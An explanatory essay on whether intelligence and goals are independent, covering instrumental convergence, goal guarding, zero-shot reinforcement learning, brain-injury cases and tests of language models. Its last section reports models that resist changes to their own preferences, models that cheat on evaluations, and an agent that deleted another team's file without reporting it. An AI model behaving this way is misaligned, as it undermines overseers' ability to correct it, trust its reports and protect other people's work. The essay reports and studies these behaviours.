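Goal guarding is one example of what Bostrom and others call instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals help with such a wide range of final goals that we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. Other commonly listed examples include staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. If this is right, we can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

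In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines how far such predictions hold. He imagines an agent whose utility function is generated at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and proves that it is more likely to choose one option over another if the first leaves open everything the second does and more. Surviving and gathering information widen an agent's options in roughly this way. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and then the prediction may depend on the agent's goals.

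Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and only 5/6 from raising the chance of a good one, so it eliminates the bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please might assign 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It gets 1/3 from eliminating an outcome it doesn't want and 1/2 from raising the chance of the one it wants, so it makes the opposite choice.

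Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover every case and still predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to do. Predictions based on power are more useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. His proofs don't cover whether agents would guard their goals against change, because he assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rational agents are biased towards preserving their desires, even when those desires are random.

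Other philosophers and bloggers doubt that instrumental convergence can support strong conclusions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. Arepo (2026), in the post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people have used the term too loosely to make clear predictions with it, and suspects that nobody can fix the definition. Arepo thinks that even on the most favourable reading it is a poor model of how AI systems behave, yet people who worry about an AI takeover still rely on it heavily.

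These are good reasons not to predict a particular AI system's behaviour from instrumental convergence alone. They are weaker objections to the reasoning about the paperclip maximiser, which concerns only what an agent will do if it judges every option by the number of paperclips. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* similarly argues that anyone who predicts bad outcomes from AI has to take a view on how AI systems will select their plans.

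### When changing a goal serves the goal

An agent keeps its goal unchanged only because doing so usually helps achieve it. When changing the goal would help more, the agent has the same reason to change it. Bostrom described four such situations in 2012.

One reason an agent might change its own goals is signalling. If other agents can see its goals, they may refuse to deal with it if it would break its word whenever that served those goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) suggests that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, making others more willing to deal with it. Other agents may also have preferences about what an agent's goals should be, and may reward it for changing them.

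An agent can also have preferences about its own goals. Someone who wants to be motivated by compassion would welcome a change in their goals that a paperclip maximiser would resist. Finally, goals take up memory and processing time, so an agent may gain more than it risks by deleting a part of its utility function that covers a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it promptly rewrites its goal.

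The captor in this story can read the maximiser's source code. Otherwise the threat might fail, since the maximiser could pretend to change and go back to making paperclips later. Häggström adds that the outcome depends on how the maximiser makes decisions. It would give in if it followed either of the classical versions of decision theory. It would apparently refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial version developed partly to make agents immune to this sort of blackmail.

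*An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis* (2020), by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström, contains many more examples of superintelligent AIs that rewrite their goals for strategic reasons. If such situations were common, some goals would be much harder to keep than others, which would count against strong orthogonality. But a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might still be possible.

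An agent that changes its goal to win a contract or escape a threat hasn't judged the new goal to be more worth pursuing. The maximiser would have adopted a worthless goal just as quickly if its captor had demanded it. The person who wants to become compassionate is closer to what Müller and Cannon mean, but that person already cared about having good goals.

### Would a narrow goal survive competition?

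*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, approaches the question through competition between agents. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but argues that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would not keep a thin goal it happened to pick up in training, such as making paperclips.

The essay mainly argues that a goal like making paperclips takes extra work to keep. The paperclip maximiser has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and keep valuing paperclips for their own sake after it learns that this goal was an accident. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, while defending itself against rivals that pursue power and intelligence directly. These rivals avoid the extra work, so the essay predicts that they will win in the long run.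 Following the philosopher Nick Land, it also predicts that the winners' goals will converge on intelligence itself, but it does not claim that the winners will be kind to us.

The essay's weaker evidence comes from human history. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, and people went on to build rockets, explore Antarctica and ruin their lives over chess. One can object that a rocket launch is still a bid for status, but the essay treats this as support for its argument, because intelligence has given the old drive a new form. But a drive for status is vague enough to take many forms, unlike the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It is also hard to tell from this history whether people gave up any goals of their own or only failed to pursue what evolution had selected them for.

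The essay raises the objection that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather computing power "for now" without valuing either for its own sake. It accepts this but questions whether the arrangement would last through repeated self-improvement. That depends heavily on how much the arrangement would disadvantage the maximiser, which the essay doesn't estimate. A patient maximiser could put off making paperclips for a million years and meanwhile behave almost exactly like a rival that only wanted power. The rival may have disadvantages of its own, since an agent that values intelligence for its own sake will sometimes acquire more than it needs to win.

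The essay calls the lock-in objection "the real crux". A machine with a silly goal might gain a decisive lead and disable every competitor. The essay replies that the winner would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which takes a great deal of thought. That is a good reason to expect the winner to stay intelligent, but it doesn't show that the winner would start to want intelligence for its own sake.

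Another reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that vast numbers of simple agents that copy themselves and change quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. A different reader complained that the claim has no implications for alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals we intend. A more sympathetic reader had trouble making one of the essay's predictions precise enough to bet on. The essay does list some findings that would count against its claim, such as self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they had inherited, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursued intelligence.

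Even if the essay is right about who wins, no agent has to change its goal for that to happen. Every paperclip maximiser could keep its goal intact and still lose to something else. Winning also wouldn't show that the winner's goal was worth pursuing. Carlsmith's 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, explored ways in which good values might have an inherent disadvantage against others, such as "locust-like" ones.

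### What goal guarding assumes about the agent

The defence of goal guarding depends on the assumption that a rational agent will judge the future by its current goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that taking the means to one's ends requires this. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants the wall to be blue. They argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

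In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 1,000 paperclips over the next year. Alternatively, it can adopt a goal that awards one point for every second that passes. It would then make no paperclips but would collect about 31.5 million points. What it does depends on how it judges the future:

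| How the agent judges the future | If it keeps its goal | If it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 1,000 | 0 | Keeps its goal |
| By whatever goal it has at the time | 1,000 | 31.5 million | Switches |
| By whether it will fail at a goal it still has | No failure | No failure | Could do either |

An agent like the one in the middle row would rush to adopt the easiest goal it could find, and it is hard to see why anyone would build one. Southan says he and his co-authors claim only that an agent that abandoned its goals wouldn't be making a mistake about means and ends. They don't assume an agent like the one in the middle row or predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Their claim fits the wide reading of the means-end principle, on which the husband who can get a sapphire ring only by stealing it may give up on the ring.

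Another participant in the discussion accepted much of this but thought the danger remained. Gandhi wanted to avoid murder and would probably have resisted any attempt to change that. People seem to judge the future by what they care about now, and current AI systems seem to do so to some extent. The participant also knew of no satisfactory way to describe an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goals. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it makes goal guarding depend on what kind of agent people build, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would hold for any likely superintelligence, however alien.

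Southan seems right about that, though the assumption is weaker than it may look. Gandhi had no explicit utility function, so an agent can guard its goals without one. It only needs to care about something definite enough to compare possible futures by, and to keep caring long enough to act on the comparison.

Some agents may not meet even this condition. *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that most possible minds don't maximise utility in the usual sense, and so rejects the premise that every agent must have goals. But Grace (2021) points out that an agent with incoherent preferences has an incentive to reform them, and that the people or processes that create agents have similar incentives. For instance, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. To stop losing money, it has to give up at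 least one of these preferences. Its present preferences don't determine which one, so it has no settled goal to protect until it decides.

Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture an agent's final goal moving through the space of all possible goals as the agent reflects, until it reaches a point where it stays. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points in the space are possible resting places. If there are moral truths that every intelligent agent would discover and obey, there may be only one resting place. The number could also be somewhere in between, which would leave designers less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Häggström says they would then have to work out which resting places are good for people, and make sure that a superintelligence starts with a goal that will drift towards one of them.

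## Whether skill and goals come apart in minds that can be built

AIXI can pursue almost any goal, but nobody can build it. In agents that people can build, how independent skill and goals are depends on the design.

### Choosing a goal and swapping it

Suppose engineers want a robot that fetches coffee in an office building. They could build it from three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each action will lead to, a reward function that scores the predicted results, and a planner that searches for the highest-scoring actions. If they later want the robot to collect rubbish, they replace the reward function and keep the other two parts, since the world model's predictions about doors and lifts are just as useful for the new task.

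Alternatively, the engineers could let the robot practise fetching coffee until it has good habits. It would then store estimates of how much reward each action tends to bring, or just a tendency to turn left at the lift, and act without consulting a model. If the engineers started rewarding it for collecting rubbish instead, it would still turn left at the lift until it had practised the new task. It might not even have stored where the bins are, because that information didn't help it fetch coffee.

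Researchers call the planning robot model-based and the practised robot model-free. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses this contrast to separate two claims. Orthogonality in design means engineers could build a system to pursue any goal, while orthogonality at run time means a system could switch between arbitrary goals as it operates. The practised robot lacks orthogonality at run time, but it isn't evidence against orthogonality in design, since the engineers could have trained it on rubbish from the start.

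Bostrom's thesis requires only the design-time claim, that a mind could in principle be built with almost any combination of intelligence and goals. A reader of Millidge's essay pointed this out, and Millidge agreed that "well factoredness" might be a better name for what he was discussing. Run-time separation still matters because people who find that a finished system has the wrong goal would like to replace that goal without retraining the rest.

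Separation at run time takes a lot of computing. If the planning robot has ten possible actions at each step and looks six steps ahead, it has a million sequences to compare, and it must search again after every move. The practised robot looks up its habit. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the planner's method direct optimisation and the habit "amortised", because the agent did the heavy computation once, in training, and reuses the result. A fully flexible agent also has to learn and keep information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another. Millidge therefore sees full separation as one end of a trade-off, and he places neither humans nor powerful deep learning systems at that end. Another reader suggested that large language models have a limited kind of run-time separation, since they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training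 data, which covers most goals a human might have.

### An agent trained without a task

The best technical case for separating skill from goals at run time is zero-shot reinforcement learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which the agent receives a reward function only after training and must then act on it without further planning or learning. If this works, the agent can adapt to new goals as flexibly as a planner while using little more computation than a habit requires.

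The leading method uses forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced. It starts from a quantity called the successor measure, M. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy π. M is the total time it can expect to spend in each state s′, with later moments counting for less:

M(s, a, s′) = sum over all steps t of γ^t × (probability of being in s′ at step t)

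Here γ is a number a little below 1. M describes only where the agent will be, so it contains no reward. When someone supplies a reward r for each state, the total reward the agent can expect is

Q(s, a) = sum over all states s′ of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

Suppose an agent predicts that turning left at a junction will lead to 6 units of time in the kitchen and 1 in the laboratory. Turning left is worth 6 if each unit of time in the kitchen earns a reward of 1, but only 1 if the reward is for time in the laboratory instead. The prediction is the same in both cases.

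This scores one policy under any reward, but the agent also needs to find the best policy for each reward, and there are infinitely many rewards. Touati and Ollivier give each task a code, z, which is a list of d numbers, and train two neural networks. The forward network, F, describes where the agent will go if it takes an action and then pursues task z. The backward network, B, describes each state by the ways of reaching it. Training adjusts them until

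M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, and ρ(s′) is how often the state occurs in the training data. When someone reveals a reward, the agent works out the code for it:

z = average over the training data of r(s′) × B(s′)

From then on, the agent always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Putting the approximation for M into the formula for Q turns the sum over states into F · z, so F · z is the total reward the agent can expect from each action if it keeps following the same policy. If these forecasts are correct and the policy picks the action with the highest forecast in every state, the policy can't be improved. Touati and Ollivier prove that if training is perfect, the agent acts optimally for every bounded reward.

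In the junction example, suppose that only time spent in the two rooms can earn reward and that each room makes up half of the training data. Suppose also that the rooms are so hard to leave that F hardly depends on the task. Let B be (1, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 1) for the laboratory, and let F be (12, 2) for turning left and (2, 12) for turning right.

| Reward | Code z | Left | Right | Choice |
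|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the kitchen | (½, 0) | 6 | 1 | Left |
| 1 for the laboratory, −1 for the kitchen | (−½, ½) | −5 | 5 | Right |

The agent now avoids the room it used to seek, and neither network has changed.

The method also works on much harder problems. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body, then gave it 45 different rewards for things like jumping or moving forward. It earned 61% as much reward as agents the team trained from scratch for each task, and a larger version earned 72%. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18% more reward than the smaller version, but it needed at least 30 minutes for an episode that Meta Motivo finished in 12 seconds, including the time to work out the code.

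In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on a real humanoid robot. With the same trained model, the robot could walk at a requested speed, raise its arms, sit or crouch, depending on the reward. When the team added a reward for raised arms to one for moving backwards, the robot did both at once.

### What the agent cannot want

A list of d numbers can't describe every possible goal. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Suppose the robot at the junction has a lamp that was red and blue equally often in each room during training, and someone now offers a reward of 1 for red and −1 for blue. The positive and negative terms cancel, so the code is (0, 0) and every action scores 0. The goal is easy to state, but this agent can't pursue it. Engineers could train another agent whose B records the lamp, so skill and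 this goal are still separable at design time.

Adding more numbers helps, but Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact solution needs at least as many numbers as there are possible pairs of state and action. An agent with four actions in a building with 1,000 positions would need at least 4,000 numbers, and a body that moves continuously would need infinitely many. With any fewer, the agent's forecasts can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards.

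Training is also unstable because F depends on the agent's policies, which depend on F. Zheng and colleagues found that the standard method had not converged after 100,000 training steps, even in a world with three states and three actions. Their simpler version predicts only which states the policy that collected the data would reach. It converged, and it performed 24% better on average across ten harder domains. But it makes only one round of improvements to the original policy, so it may not find the best policy.

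The latest results are still modest. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the agent works out the code. The usual method fits the reward as closely as possible across all states, so it can get the best states wrong if they are rare. The new method pushes the estimated rewards of good states above those of bad ones. This raised a forward-backward agent's average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, but the agent still succeeded only 3.1% of the time on a task with two cubes.

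"Without rewards" also needs some qualification. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the forward-backward method "pseudo reward-free" because it needs task codes during training. In effect, the agent practises on many made-up goals. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) adds that current methods assume someone will give the agent a set of states labelled with their rewards. Otherwise, the agent has to explore to find out what the goal is.

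Both humanoid teams also built in some preferences before anyone chose a goal. They used recordings of human movement to make the agents move like people, and Li and colleagues added penalties for actions that might damage the robot. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare Meta Motivo with the retrained agents. These evaluators judged Meta Motivo more natural on 83% of the reward tasks, even though it earned less reward. The team's explanation is that the reward functions left many details of movement unspecified, and the human recordings supplied them.

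These agents are good evidence that a single set of skills can serve many goals, including opposite ones, and that engineers can already build agents with such skills. But their goals are about where a body is and how fast it moves. Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so it cannot represent a patient in pain or try to relieve that pain.

### Beliefs and values that change together

Taylor, who proposed measuring strong orthogonality by the length of an agent's code, doubts that more capable agents will fit the usual division between beliefs, which converge on the truth as an agent gets smarter, and values, which stay fixed. Her obliqueness thesis says that real agents have parts that fit neither description. It rejects both strong orthogonality and the view that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. It holds that getting smarter tends to change an agent's values, but different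 agents can still end up with different ones.

One of her arguments starts from the premise that no agent in a complex world has enough computing power to calculate expected utility exactly. An agent of low intelligence will therefore tend to have preferences that don't fit any utility function, and a smarter one will tend to make its preferences more consistent, since others can exploit inconsistent ones. If so, how closely an agent's values resemble a utility function depends on how intelligent it is.

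Taylor's model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. It runs a betting market among computer programs and settles the bets with a theorem prover. Some statements can't be proved or refuted, and the algorithm could end up with any of a wide range of probabilities for these, much as an agent could have any of a wide range of values. But these probabilities still change as the algorithm makes them consistent with its other estimates. If an agent reasoned about utilities in the same way, they would change too. She thinks the trade-off between beliefs and utilities makes this more likely, because complexity can shift from one to the other.

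The model shows that a reasoner doesn't have to consist of converging beliefs and fixed values. Engineers might still be able to build one that does, for instance by keeping a utility function outside the market and using the market only for forecasts. Taylor replies that such simple divisions have a poor record in AI theory. When researchers imagine giving these systems enough computing power, some process inside the system tends to take over and pursue its own goals. That is a reason for caution about such designs, though it comes mostly from thought experiments.

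She also argues that intelligent agents notice symmetries. Someone may feel that a perfect copy of them wouldn't be them because its atoms would be different. If they learn that two carbon atoms in the same state are physically indistinguishable, they may decide that the difference they cared about doesn't exist. Taylor observes that people who have thought longer about such arguments are more likely to accept them. But people who spend years on them probably wanted consistent values to begin with. Parfit's man knows that Tuesdays are just like other days, and he still prefers agony on a Tuesday. Noticing a symmetry changes an agent's values only if the agent already objects to treating like cases differently.

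### A goal about a substance that does not exist

Her argument from changing concepts is harder to answer. Engineers have to state a goal in terms of some theory of what exists, and a more intelligent agent may replace that theory.

In the late eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. An AI built on this theory might have the final goal of storing as much caloric as possible. If it then learned modern physics, it would discover that there is no such fluid, and its original utility function would assign zero to every possible future.

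To go on pursuing anything like its old goal, the AI must find a modern quantity to put in caloric's place. Energy is a candidate, because nobody can create or destroy it. But scientists also thought that caloric passed through a steam engine without being used up. In an ideal engine, this is true of entropy and not of heat energy. When heat flows into something, its entropy rises by the amount of heat divided by the absolute temperature. Suppose the AI can put either 1,200 joules of heat into a large tank at 600 kelvin or 1,000 joules into a large tank at 300 kelvin:

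| What "caloric" now means | Tank at 600 K | Tank at 300 K | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fluid itself | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Energy | 1,200 joules | 1,000 joules | 600 K |
| Entropy | 2.0 joules per kelvin | 3.3 joules per kelvin | 300 K |

The old goal doesn't determine which row is right, because whoever wrote it believed that one substance had both properties. More data about heat won't help, because the AI's account of the physics involved is already complete. After learning a fact, it has to make what looks very much like a choice of values. Taylor concludes that an agent's intelligence affects its goals by changing the concepts it uses. Researchers have proposed ways to carry a goal over into a new theory, but she finds none of them satisfactory.

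Most goals are probably more robust than this one. Physicists learned that tables are mostly empty space, but they can still recognise and use them. A paperclip maximiser that learned some new physics could presumably still recognise a paperclip as an arrangement of matter, with some doubtful cases. Taylor would say that this arrangement looks increasingly arbitrary as the agent's theories improve, but an arbitrary concept can still be usable.

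A better theory also doesn't lead an agent towards goals that are good for people. Filling the world with entropy would be as bad for them as filling it with energy. Taylor says explicitly that her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligences would be morally good. If she is right, giving an AI system a good goal is harder than the orthogonality thesis suggests, because the system's own discoveries may lead it to abandon that goal.

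### Do minds need values to think?

In August 2026, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence can't be separated from values, because a mind without built-in values couldn't tell what is relevant and so couldn't think effectively about anything.

The argument depends on the frame problem, which Heylighen describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. If a language model chose a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it would have 10^2000 answers to compare. An agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then evaluated every possibility would never act.

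Animals avoid this because they evolved quick ways to rule things out. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry without considering the thousands of other things it could do with it. The taste is both a prediction that the berry may be poisonous and a judgement that it is bad. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together and that values filter what deserves attention.

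Heylighen thinks language models solved the problem in a similar way. They learn from human writing which words are likely to come next, and they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. For example, "morally wrong" is far more likely than "a type of motor sport" to follow "Killing innocent people is". Heylighen imagines asking a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. He argues that the model would not suggest using people, even if it had the knowledge to turn living tissue into paperclips, because nothing in its training text would make this a plausible next step.

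Heylighen is surely right that a working mind has to ignore nearly everything. The zero-shot agents do this too. The robot that couldn't pursue goals involving its lamp had learned a description of the world that left the lamp out. But a filter only has to pick out what matters for the agent's goal, and the goal can be anything, so an agent that needs some values in order to think doesn't need good ones. Chess programs use estimates of which positions are promising instead of examining 10^88 games, and some learned those estimates entirely from winning and losing against themselves. These programs judge relevance very well without any concern for anyone's welfare. In the same way, an experienced burglar notices the alarm, the dog and the open window, and ignores the wallpaper.

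The same reply works against Heylighen's claim that no paperclip maximiser could succeed because it could never list all the obstacles in its way, from termites to meteorites. Companies can't list every obstacle either, but they still make a great many paperclips by dealing with the most likely ones.

Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger because it concerns a real way of making minds. Training on human writing seems to make some pairings of skill and values much easier to produce than others. But people also write thrillers, propaganda and fraudulent letters, and a model that predicts human writing well must be able to continue those too. Heylighen accepts that developers need to teach models to refuse requests for bomb instructions or blackmail notes, and that users can sometimes get around this training. A model that explains how to build a bomb when tricked has learned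 the knowledge without reliably learning a value to go with it. Fine-tuning experiments can test how easily further training changes a model's values while leaving its knowledge in place.

### Patients who kept their intelligence

Brain injuries come closest to testing whether people need values to think. In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man who had lost part of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the lower front of the brain, when surgeons removed a tumour. Damasio called him Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he couldn't keep a job, lost his savings in a business venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice.

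In the laboratory, Elliot could think of many ways to handle a social problem, foresee their consequences and plan the steps to a goal. He also reasoned normally about moral dilemmas. After producing a long list of options in one session, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Another of Damasio's patients with similar damage spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, considering other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested one of the dates, the patient accepted it at once. If Heylighen is right, a mind that had lost its filter would behave much like this.

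Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposed that past experience leaves us with bodily feelings about certain kinds of choice, and that these feelings steer us away from bad options before we have thought them through. In 1994 he, Antoine Bechara and other colleagues introduced a test of the problem, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Two decks pay $100 per card but carry occasional large losses, so ten cards lose $250 on balance. The other two pay $50 per card but have smaller losses, so ten cards gain $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to the $100 decks.

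In a 1997 study by the same group, healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from a losing deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients didn't sweat more, and some kept choosing from the losing decks even after identifying them.

Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the profitable ones had the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before choosing from the profitable decks, which suggests that sweating reflects the size of the stakes more than a warning of a bad choice. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. If so, the task gives little reason to think that unconscious feelings guide people before they know what to do.

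In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found a simpler explanation for the patients' results. In the original task, the losing decks start with a run of wins, so players have to give up an early preference for them. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have done badly on the original task because they had trouble unlearning that preference, not because they cared too little about the future.

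These criticisms weaken the theory of bodily feelings more than they weaken the observations of Elliot's life. Elliot apparently wanted ordinary things, such as work and a marriage, and failed to get them, so he is not a human version of the paperclip maximiser. His case shows that someone can keep the abilities that intelligence tests measure but lose much of the ability to reach their own goals. This is evidence that people need some working sense of value to act effectively, even for selfish ends. It is much weaker evidence about machines, since a chess program can choose quickly between two equally good moves without having feelings about either.

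## What tests of AI systems show

Researchers can train many versions of one language model, change a single thing at a time, and put the same questions to each version, whereas neurologists have to study whatever injuries their patients have. The language model experiments are the best evidence so far on whether intelligence and goals are separable in practice. They are weaker evidence about what is possible, since nearly all of these models learned from similar human writing.

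### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like a utility function, and whether it changes as models become more capable. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one they preferred, "A" or "B". Models may favour whichever option comes first, so they asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers.

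They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability, using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the gap of 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's answers, its preferences are coherent.

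Larger models had more coherent preferences. Preferences form a cycle if, for example, someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Deciding each of those three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' preferences formed cycles less than 1% of the time. This fits Taylor's prediction that smarter agents will have more consistent preferences. However, consistency doesn't limit what an agent wants, since an agent that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would be perfectly consistent.

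The models' preferences also became more alike as their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went up. This suggests that, in practice, current methods pair high capability with a fairly narrow range of values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, an equally capable model that learned from different text might have different preferences, and the finding would not count against the orthogonality thesis. The models don't seem to be converging on moral truth either, since the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

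Some of the convergence may come from better measurement. If two small models have identical preferences but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise, those utilities will correlate at only 0.5. For two larger models that also have identical preferences, but with only 5% noise, the correlation will be 0.95, although their preferences are no more alike than the small models' were. A small model that always answers "A" will also look indifferent to everything once its answers to both orders of the options are pooled, when it may only be bad at following the question.

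Critics have focused on the forced choice. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values models appear to hold in surveys can depend heavily on the question format. A model that has to pick "A" or "B" can't answer that two groups of people matter equally, so a slight tendency in its wording can look like a moral ranking. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright. They see this as a sign of hidden bias, but it could also mean that the forced choices measure something other than what the model would act on.

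There is some evidence against that second reading. The team could predict a model's preferences from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered in their own words, for example when choosing one painting to save from a museum fire. This links the questionnaire to other behaviour, though choosing a painting in a conversation is very different from running a hospital.

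Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This looks like a mild form of goal guarding, though they point out that it doesn't show that present models resist changes to their preferences. They also retrained a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. So even if capable models end up with similar values by default, developers can still change those values afterwards.

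### Safety scores and cheating rates

In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. More capable models did better on several tests, including some of moral judgement, but worse on others, because their broader knowledge includes more about making weapons. The researchers warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

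High scores on tests of moral judgement are also weak evidence of good values, because a professor of ethics who ignores his own advice would pass them too. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite newer studies in which more capable models agreed more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety training, and say that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. On their account, capability and good behaviour go together in today's products because companies work to develop both.

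Evaluators have since moved towards testing how models behave as agents. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests of hacking skill, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text within set limits. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if the rules banned it or it went outside the task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%.

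CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. AISI was more cautious, saying in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "and not just raw capability". AISI's claim seems right. Chance alone could explain the differences among the three GPT models, and all the models were near the frontier, so their range of capability was too narrow to reveal much of a trend.

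The security startup Gray Swan found much larger differences in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

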